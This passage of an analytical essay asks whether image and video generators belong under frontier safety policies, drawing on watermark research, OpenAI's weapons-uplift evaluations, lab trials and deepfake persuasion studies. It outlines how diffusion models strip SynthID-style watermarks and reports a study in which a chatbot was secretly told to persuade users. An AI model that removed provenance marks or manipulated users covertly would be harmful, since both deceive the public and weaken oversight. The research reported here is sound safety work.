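These labelling rules depend on two kinds of provenance technology. The first is the C2PA metadata standard, which attaches a signed record to a file. The record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so software can tell if anyone has changed the picture since the signing. A valid record is good evidence of where a picture came from, but a missing record shows very little, because a screenshot has no record and many platforms delete metadata when users upload a file. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description.

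SynthID, Google's watermark, is harder to lose because it is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves. Such watermarks can survive cropping, compression and screenshots, but they are much weaker against someone who tries to remove them with another image generator. The attacker adds noise to the marked picture, as developers do when they train a diffusion model. The noise hides the watermark, which is much fainter than the picture, and the generator then removes the noise and restores the picture without the watermark.

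Zhao and colleagues tested this attack in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). The attack removed at least 93% of the marks made by one of the sturdier watermarking methods of the time, while older attacks such as compression and blurring removed no more than 3%. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their tool UnMarker removed SynthID from 79% of images, a figure Google disputes.

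Watermarks therefore help against careless reposting but much less against a determined forger, who can also choose a generator that adds no mark. Labels may stop viewers from believing a fake news clip, but a victim on a video call cannot inspect a file, and a sexual image of a real person does harm even if everyone knows it is fake.

### Rules that come too late or miss open models

Critics object that media laws mostly apply only after the harm is done. Shultz and colleagues make this complaint about the EU's rules before the ban. Victims had to find the images and report them, and the strictest duties applied to the largest platforms, although most images were on small sites, often offshore. A 48-hour deadline helps, but other users can copy a picture within minutes.

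A media law can apply before anyone is harmed. Under the EU's new ban, a company may not put a system on the market without adequate safeguards, such as "safe prompt design or abuse detection", as Kitson (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. This is a condition for release, like those in a frontier safety policy, but a regulator enforces it.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. AI Forensics examined small apps that users had built on models shared on Hugging Face. The site's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but only 3% of the apps in the audit moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. According to the article, bans target consumer products with a name and a download page. If a government shuts one down, people can still use the underlying model to build another.

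Early evidence on enforcement is not encouraging either. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online on the day the EU's ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites have little reason to leave voluntarily.

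Supporters of media rules can reply that most abusers are not engineers. They use websites they find through a search engine and pay for by card, so authorities can put pressure on the companies that connect them to these sites. When the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) looked for undressing tools, it found none made specifically for that purpose in Apple's and Google's app stores, but Google's search engine led to websites that recommended them. App stores are an imperfect barrier, since a few months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found about a hundred apps in the same two stores that could undress people. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve, and search engines to drop a site once authorities have seized it.

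Pressure on search engines and payment providers makes tools for sexual imagery and fraud harder to find and to profit from, even if the developer has never written a safety policy. It would not stop someone who runs an open model at home, but neither would a frontier safety policy.

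## Can a generated image or video help someone make a weapon?

An image or video generator could more plausibly contribute to making weapons than to any other danger that both OpenAI and Google track, and both companies' weapons thresholds cover help in any form. OpenAI appears to be the only company that has published tests of whether image models could help someone make a weapon, and its results have changed as the models improved.

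### DALL·E 3 and its inaccurate diagrams

OpenAI first reported such a test in October 2023, when it added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), red teamers (people who look for harmful uses before a release) tried to make the model produce diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found minimal risk, which OpenAI attributed to inaccurate images, refusals, and a weapon-maker's need for materials and equipment as well as information.

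Of these reasons, only the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still matters much. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot faces the same difficulty, though, and OpenAI now treats its chatbots as High in biology anyway. The testers found scientific errors in chemistry, biology and physics, and OpenAI called the model "unfit and incapable for such uses", but they were testing a diffusion model from 2023. The refusals showed how the safeguards behaved, and gave little evidence of what the model could have drawn without them.

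OpenAI added native image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) said the model could "use everything it knows" to make images. It acknowledged that without safeguards the model could provide schematics and instructions for weapons, but concluded that no additional tests under the Preparedness Framework were necessary. This was defensible at the time, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for biological threats, and a picture drawn from low-risk knowledge is probably low-risk too. That reasoning no longer applied once OpenAI began treating its language models as High for biological threats.

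### One expert's verdict on infographics

In April 2026, OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 could help a novice make a dangerous substance. Its staff wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that would give this help, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the images were "in limited cases" accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology, and wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images.

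This is the best published evidence that image generators belong under the weapons thresholds, but it is weak. The expert judged whether the pictures were accurate and inferred that they might be useful, but nobody gave them to a novice. OpenAI did not report how many prompts the test included, how many images worried the expert, what standard the expert applied, or whether the model could search the web. The only sample size in the card's section on biological risk, 772 images, is for a test of the monitor that blocks dangerous pictures.

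The most important omission is a comparison with text. Without one, readers can't tell from the expert's verdict whether an infographic adds anything to what a textbook or an unfiltered chatbot offers.

It is also hard to know how worrying the "limited cases" are, because OpenAI published no breakdown of them. Suppose the expert approved one image in twenty. If the good images were scattered at random, a novice who made twenty would have no way to tell which one to trust, and might be worse off than with a book. But if the model reliably got one particular request right, anyone who made that request would get a correct picture.

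Accuracy can also improve faster than it seems to. Imagine an infographic with 20 details that all have to be right, each of which the model gets right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole picture is correct is

P(all correct) = q²⁰

At q = 0.95 this is about 36%, and at q = 0.99 it is about 82%. The numbers are invented, real errors tend to cluster, and many errors are harmless. Still, an improvement in each detail that a casual user would barely notice can turn a generator that gets most technical diagrams wrong into one that gets most of them right. DALL·E 3's poor results were therefore weak evidence of how its successors would perform.

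### The same exam, answered in pictures

OpenAI used a different method for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September. It took the biology and cybersecurity questions it already used to test language models and told the image model to draw its answers. Each picture had to contain a visible scratchpad, where the model worked through the problem, and a final answer. Graders marked only the final answer, using the usual criteria. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), neither of the two models in the release crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

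The scratchpad is there because language models do better on hard questions when they can write out intermediate steps, and an image model that has to produce only the answer would probably seem less capable than it is. But a picture has limited room, and one garbled word could spoil a correct line of reasoning. OpenAI published no scores, so readers can't tell whether the models fell just short of the thresholds or far below them. The company kept the High biological safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

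Cybersecurity was new to these tests. In April OpenAI had ruled out cybersecurity risk without testing, arguing that image models can't write and run code. By September it was making that kind of argument only about AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not explain the change, but testing was the better choice, because a picture can contain a program's code, and ordinary text-recognition software can turn that picture into a file that runs. The September test result supports April's conclusion about cyberattacks.

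OpenAI's finding of possible biological uplift in April is consistent with its September finding that a model was below the threshold, because the tests measured different things. The expert judged how useful pictures were, looking for any that was both harmful and correct, while the exam measured the model's knowledge and reasoning across many questions. A model could do poorly on the exam and still produce such a picture, just as someone can fail an exam in car mechanics and still draw one correct diagram of a brake.

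The exam also gave no credit for drawing, such as the shape of a piece of equipment, the order of the panels or the arrows between them, so it tested only the text in the images. The April exercise had the opposite weakness, because a few accurate infographics don't show that the model could help a novice whose first attempt had failed.

If anything, the expert's finding probably applies more strongly to the newer model, Images 2.5, which OpenAI advertises as producing more accurate infographics than its predecessor. OpenAI reported no second round of expert review, though one would have been more useful than the exam for judging what a picture adds.

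The product around an image model can also do more than the model alone. When one of the language models that OpenAI treats as High in biology researches and plans a picture first, the image model no longer has to fit its reasoning into a corner of the image. The September result is therefore closer to a lower limit on what the combined product could draw without safeguards than to an estimate of it.

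Images 2.6 has its own system card, which covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The two earlier methods, in which an expert looks at infographics or a grader reads an answer off a canvas, weren't designed for the animated loops that OpenAI added in this version. Neither method judges movement, which seems to be the most likely way for a picture to convey something that text can't.

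### What novices lack in the laboratory

OpenAI assumed in its April test that a correct picture could help a novice, but that depends on what is stopping them. A novice who lacks a fact can get it from text, while one who has the whole protocol and still keeps ruining the experiment may need to see how a competent person does it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the missing ingredient tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." The standard scientific example comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no one who had built a working one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one running.

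The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for years in the 1990s, with plenty of money and a member who had graduate training in virology, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. A lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the reason, along with poor organisation and bad luck.

Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge, and pictures help with them to different degrees. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, such as what a healthy sample looks like or how full a container should be. A good picture can easily convey this. Some is physical skill. A video can show the movement to aim for but not the pressure or the feel, so the learner still has to practise. Some comes only from belonging to a group of practitioners, such as a sense of which odd results to ignore. It is hard to see how a generator would supply that.

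The most informative experiment on how much AI helps with laboratory work tested LLMs rather than generated images, but its results bear on images too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

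The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field.

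| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI by luck, if AI made no difference. AI did not detectably help people complete the core tasks, which was the main measure. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.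 The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

A modest benefit is much less than many people expected. Subject experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. They had some reason to expect this, because the models do well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026).

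In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

An earlier laboratory trial, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had results in the same direction as Active Site's. Ten employees with no bench experience attempted a routine procedure, some with ChatGPT and some without. The results slightly favoured those using ChatGPT, but ten people are far too few to support a conclusion.

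So the novices gained a lot of knowledge but did only slightly better in the lab, because something other than knowledge was holding them back. This affects how to interpret OpenAI's September exam. Exam scores seem to overstate how much chatbots help novices, but they could understate how much image generators help, because a test that ignores drawing could miss help with the part of the work that text handles badly.

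### What the YouTube ratings suggest

Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants with access to AI kept watching videos even though they did fewer internet searches overall. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text does.

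This gives some support to the idea that images and video help people carry out procedures, but it is far from a test of it. All participants had access to YouTube, so the trial didn't compare people with and without video. The helpfulness ratings are also opinions, and people can enjoy a video without learning much from it. The researchers found no clear difference in how much AI helped with cell culture between people who searched YouTube more and those who searched less. Participants who uploaded more images to the language models didn't succeed more often either, though that concerns models interpreting images rather than generating them.

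More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. The task may be easier than its reputation suggests, or free videos may already teach much of what a mentor would.

If free videos are the explanation, seeing a technique performed helps a great deal, and real footage already shows it. That would weaken the case for testing video generators. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological uplift includes YouTube, so a generated clip of a common technique would add almost nothing, however realistic it looked.

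Pictures would also have done little to help people in the trial choose the right pieces of DNA and reagents for molecular cloning, which the language models frequently got wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the other group did, but it asked for the correct ones about as often. Illustrating a wrong choice wouldn't correct it, and might make a novice more confident in it.

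### Learning a manual skill from pictures

Research on teaching has tested more directly whether people learn a task better by seeing it than by reading about it, though only with harmless tasks. In *Learning a procedural task*, Michas and Berry (2000) used text, line drawings, text with drawings, a video, or stills from the video to teach people to bandage a hand. People who had text with drawings or the video did better than those who had text alone. The psychologists concluded that what helped was information about the actions themselves, which several formats can supply.

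That result matters for image generators because an infographic combines text and drawings. A still image with good labels may provide much of the benefit of a film, and current generators are best at still images.

Movement can add something as well. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, combined 26 studies that compared moving pictures with still ones. They measured the advantage as

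d = (average score with animation − average score with still pictures) ÷ standard deviation

Across all kinds of learning, animations had a fairly small advantage over still pictures (d = 0.37). The advantage was larger for procedures that people carry out with their hands (d = 1.06). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who saw an animation of such a procedure did better than about 86% of those who saw still pictures. This second estimate is less certain than the overall average because only a minority of the comparisons involved manual procedures.

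Video can replace a teacher, at least for simple skills. In *Teaching suturing and knot-tying skills to medical students* (Xeroulis et al., 2007), 60 students practised stitching. Those who could consult a video while practising did about as well as those who got expert feedback after each attempt.

These experiments make it quite likely that visual instruction helps with manual work in general, but the results are harder to apply to weapons. Someone tying a knot can see within a minute whether it holds, while a biological procedure can take days, and a novice may not find out until the end that an early step went wrong. Good demonstrations might matter more when practice gives so little feedback, or they might matter less if most failures come from contamination, wrong materials or faulty reasoning that no demonstration would reveal.

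### Are generated procedures correct?

The teaching studies are also limited because they used drawings and videos made by people who knew the task. A generator can produce a convincing demonstration of a technique that doesn't work.

One of the few tests of this comes from surgery, which is a fair stand-in for laboratory work because small movements matter and a layperson can't tell good technique from bad. In *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), researchers gave Google's Veo 3 the start of real surgical recordings and had it generate what came next. Four qualified surgeons rated the clips as excellent visually but poor in how the instruments moved, how the tissue responded, and whether the actions served any surgical purpose.

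A novice who learned from such a clip could be worse off than one who had only text. A reader can notice a gap in a written protocol, but a generated video has no visible gaps. It may also end with a perfect-looking result even if the method would have failed, because the generator has learned what success looks like. Models newer than Veo 3, which is from 2025, may do better, but Google DeepMind still lists complex motion as a difficulty for Gemini Omni Flash.

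Gaps in training data may be a more lasting obstacle to learning something dangerous from a generated video. Common laboratory techniques are easy to find on film. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published filmed methods since 2006, on the premise that written ones are hard to reproduce. A generator trained on such footage is probably most accurate about techniques that anyone can already watch. It has the least training data on dangerous procedures that nobody has filmed, which is where a demonstration would be most useful.

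Generators built on language models can partly get around this because they can draw on text as well as footage. They can also tailor a picture to the user, for example by redrawing a diagram to match the equipment in a photograph, which no existing film can do. OpenAI's expert apparently saw accurate images, and OpenAI did not report that the expert identified any of them as copies, though it also did not describe a search for originals. There is no comparable published result for a video generator. The evidence therefore supports concern about image generators with a language model's knowledge much more than concern about systems like Veo 3.

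### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured how much a generated image or video helps anyone perform a laboratory procedure. An experiment could measure this using a harmless procedure similar in difficulty to a dangerous one. One group would get written instructions alone, and three others would get the same instructions with generated images, generated video, or real footage. The gap between the text group and the generated-image group would directly measure visual procedural uplift, and the gap between the real and generated video groups would show how much the generator's mistakes reduce performance.

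Size is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 55% succeed with text and pictures raise that to 65%, the formula gives about 370 people per group, or nearly 1,500 for all four. That is almost ten times as many as Active Site recruited, and each of its participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory. A task that takes an afternoon would be far cheaper, but it would reveal less about work in which mistakes surface days later.

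OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with much less effort, since it already has prompts, images and an expert. Several experts could rate the images alongside a language model's written answers to the same prompts, using a model without safeguards. OpenAI could then publish how often the image contained something useful that the text lacked. This would still measure expert opinion rather than what a novice can do, but it would add the text comparison that the April test left out.

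## Do generated images and video change beliefs at scale?

The argument that frontier safety policies should track manipulation applies to image and video generators only if their output changes many people's minds. That requires that viewers can't tell generated video from real footage, that video persuades them more than text would, and that cheap production lets someone reach enough people to change what a population believes or does. Researchers have tested the first two conditions in controlled experiments. The evidence on the third comes mostly from election campaigns and influence operations, where it is much harder to isolate the effect of AI.

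### Telling generated video from real footage

Viewers now do only slightly better than guessing at telling generated video from real video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips each of everyday scenes. Half the clips were real and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

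Someone who calls every clip real would also score 50%, so the researchers used a second measure that separates skill from suspicion:

d′ = z(share of generated clips called generated) − z(share of real clips called generated)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A viewer who can't tell the two kinds apart scores 0, and one who gets 84% of each kind right scores 2. The task was hard, and the average score was 0.66. Participants as a group leaned towards neither "real" nor "generated", so they were not especially gullible. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements also said they were more willing to share the clips.

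Other recent studies found similar accuracy. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips and got 60% right. They did worst on clips generated from a text description alone, recognising only 43% of them. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three human judgements on each of almost 18,000 videos of crisis events. Reviewers correctly identified generated videos 60.3% of the time and real ones 71.9% of the time. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so these figures slightly understate their ability to tell the difference. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 viewers were right 75.3% of the time, but some of the clips came from weaker generators or had obvious stylistic changes.

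A person scrolling through a feed is probably easier to fool than these participants, who knew they were looking for fakes. But people online can also see who posted a clip and what others say about it, which the experiments left out. Chatbots are not yet a reliable alternative for spotting fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

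Whether people believe a fake depends on what it shows as well as how real it looks. In 2020, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked Americans to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. So people are often most likely to doubt the fakes that would do the most damage if believed.

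The first claim still mostly holds. But if viewers already mistake most text-to-video clips for real ones, a more realistic generator can't deceive them much more. A new model probably offers little uplift in realism over the generators already on the market.

### Believing a video and being persuaded by it

A viewer can believe that a politician made a speech without agreeing with it. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) measured belief and agreement separately in 7,609 Americans. The study used 72 real clips, of which 48 were political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned a participant to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or see nothing. They then asked whether the event had happened and whether the participant agreed with the message.

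| Effect, in standard deviations | Political ads | COVID-19 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Video compared with text: belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video compared with text: agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Text compared with nothing: agreement with the message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.26 means that the average person who watched the video believed more strongly that the event happened than about 60% of those who read the transcript. For agreement, the figure is about 53%. Across all the clips, video's largest advantage in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief.

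The researchers think video's persuasive advantage may be even smaller in real life, because a good article would be less dull and more persuasive than a transcript. However, they used footage of real events, and a forger often doesn't need to win an argument. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe does damage if viewers simply believe it, so the larger effect on belief is what matters for this kind of deception.

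Barari and colleagues tested a case of this kind by showing a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a simulated Facebook feed with real stories about the 2020 Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text. The video slightly lowered people's opinion of Warren, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the fake text, the fake audio or an ordinary attack ad.

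This seems to conflict with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that video is more believable. The results may differ because Barari and colleagues tested a single scandal, which many viewers may have judged by whether it fitted their view of Warren. Video technology has also improved a great deal since 2020, so repeating the study with a current generator could give video more of an advantage. But a fake headline would still fool two readers in five, so a forger would have less need of a video.

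### What a warning label does

The labelling laws that many governments have adopted would solve much of the problem if a label made viewers disregard a fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, in a video made entirely with generative AI. Some participants first read a warning that the specific video they were about to watch was a deepfake. A control group in the first two experiments saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out.

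| Judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Specific warning | Control video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Experiment 2 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Experiment 3 | 87.5% | 56.0% | not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the video. Some of them did not believe the warning. But among participants who accepted that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

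Part of this result may have a less worrying explanation. The people and events were invented, and participants had almost no evidence about them besides the video. Some may have treated the video as information about the story, as a film audience would. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reduced one of these problems by giving all 1,250 British participants in its first experiment a written account of a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a video of an AI-generated witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who had never seen the video. The case was still fictional. *Deepfake vids degrade political reputations even when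 viewers know they're fake* (Petrova, 2026) reported similar findings by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers. Deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

Labelling has even less effect on how persuasive written arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written the text made no significant difference. There is some reason for this, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. The lingering effect of labelled deepfakes is harder to justify, because a fake confession has no value as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake.

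All of these studies measured opinions within minutes. None of them shows that a labelled deepfake still affects anyone a month later.

### Conversation compared with imagery

The largest measured effects of AI on political views come from chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Long conversations full of information worked best, which suggests that the chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts and claims, few of which would fit in a short video.

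That study compared conversation with text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared it with video. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same case, or watch something unrelated. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

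Conversation was the stronger method, but it took longer. The typical chatbot produced 614 words over seven turns, which would take several minutes to read and answer, so the video may have had more effect per minute. The video had a human speaker, and Chen and colleagues did not test an AI-made version, which might do better or worse.

Chatbots can affect behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. However, in all of these experiments, researchers asked or paid people to have the conversation, and few people would choose to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot about a topic such as tuition fees.

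In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. They secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A separate group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

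The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten targeted users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users with more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but did not change their views more. The targeted users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

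These results support Google's decision to write its manipulation threshold around interaction, since conversation has the larger effect on those who take part. But they also show why imagery can't be dismissed. A video can appear in the feed of someone who never asked a chatbot about politics, so imagery could have the larger total effect, despite being less persuasive per person, if it reaches many more people.

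### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Many experts expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 American presidential election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says it "was supposed to be the 'first AI election.'" The best-known fake of that campaign was an audio recording. About 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary.

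The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI by, for example, editing real footage or giving it a false caption. This is good evidence that AI was not essential to political deception in 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because video generators have since become much better and cheaper, and a collection of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody noticed.

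Campaigns used the technology far more openly in the 2026 midterms. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the election cycle, most of which did not disclose it. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reports that one deepfake ad drew attention in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. According to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), no federal law regulates AI in such ads, and their effect on voters was still unknown in late October.

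Whether generated images and video change beliefs at scale still appears to be unknown. No published study appears to have measured how these ads affected the vote on 3 November. The figure of 220 counts ads, not viewers, and includes any ad with AI-made material, whether or not that material misled anyone. Earlier research gives some reason to expect small effects. Velez and colleagues compare their result of 0.034 standard deviations with the effect of ordinary campaign ads on how much people like a candidate, which researchers have also described as small.

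### What helped two influence campaigns spread

Foreign influence campaigns are a better test of whether publishing large amounts of cheap content works, because their operators can publish as much as they like and have no candidate's reputation to protect. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

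The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They also spread fake audio. In one clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

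The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles, and one of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. That follower count is only an upper limit on how many people saw a link, and the stories often drew few comments.

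The same operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which took the least effort of anything in the campaign and attracted few likes, views or replies. Their articles spread further because real editors published them. The Russians relied on local staff, who produced much of the centre's research and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Both operations succeeded by relying on the credibility of real people, which a generator can't supply in bulk. OpenAI concluded that the campaigns closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

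Neither campaign depended on generated video, as far as the published accounts show. The fakes that spread were mostly audio and documents, and ChatGPT helped with the scripts. This doesn't prove that video is useless for propaganda, since OpenAI mainly sees what people do with its own products, and someone making fake footage could use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's ratings measure how far a claim spread, and a denial shows that officials were worried about a rumour, but neither shows how many people believed it.

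### Real footage dismissed as fake

Generated video could also change beliefs by making people doubt real video. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a dishonest politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found evidence in several studies that politicians who falsely called a real scandal fake gained support, and not only from their own side. The tactic worked less well against video than against written reports, so as of 2024 the benefit was largest for the medium that AI video had not affected. That may have changed, because people have since seen far more convincing fakes.

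Barari and colleagues found that party loyalty strongly affects which real clips people reject. Half of the Republicans in their study believed a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, but only 20% of the Democrats did. For a genuine clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed it was real. People may have always dismissed inconvenient news, and the study doesn't show how much of this doubt comes from deepfakes.

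Experiments that change what people see or are told give clearer evidence. In an early study using a fake video of Obama insulting Trump, the deceptive versions did not persuade more people that Obama had said the words, but they left more people unsure, according to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 90% of participants who saw a genuine video confession without a warning judged the man guilty because of it. When the researchers falsely labelled the same video a deepfake, the share fell to 66%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people less willing to rely on the real video.

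A rough calculation shows why suspicion falls mostly on real footage. If 100 out of 10,000 clips are generated, and viewers judge about 62.5% of each kind correctly, they will suspect about 63 generated clips and about 3,700 real ones, so 98% of the clips they doubt will be real. People don't question a third of everything they watch, so the actual number of mistakes is lower. But as long as fakes are a small minority and viewers are poor at spotting them, telling people to be suspicious will mostly make them doubt real footage.

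The liar's dividend is a real harm of generated video, but a frontier safety policy is poorly suited to dealing with it. People doubt genuine footage because they know good generators exist, and holding back one more model would not change that. Provenance records for such footage would probably help more, because honest sources could use them to answer claims that it is fake.

### A rough estimate for a whole population

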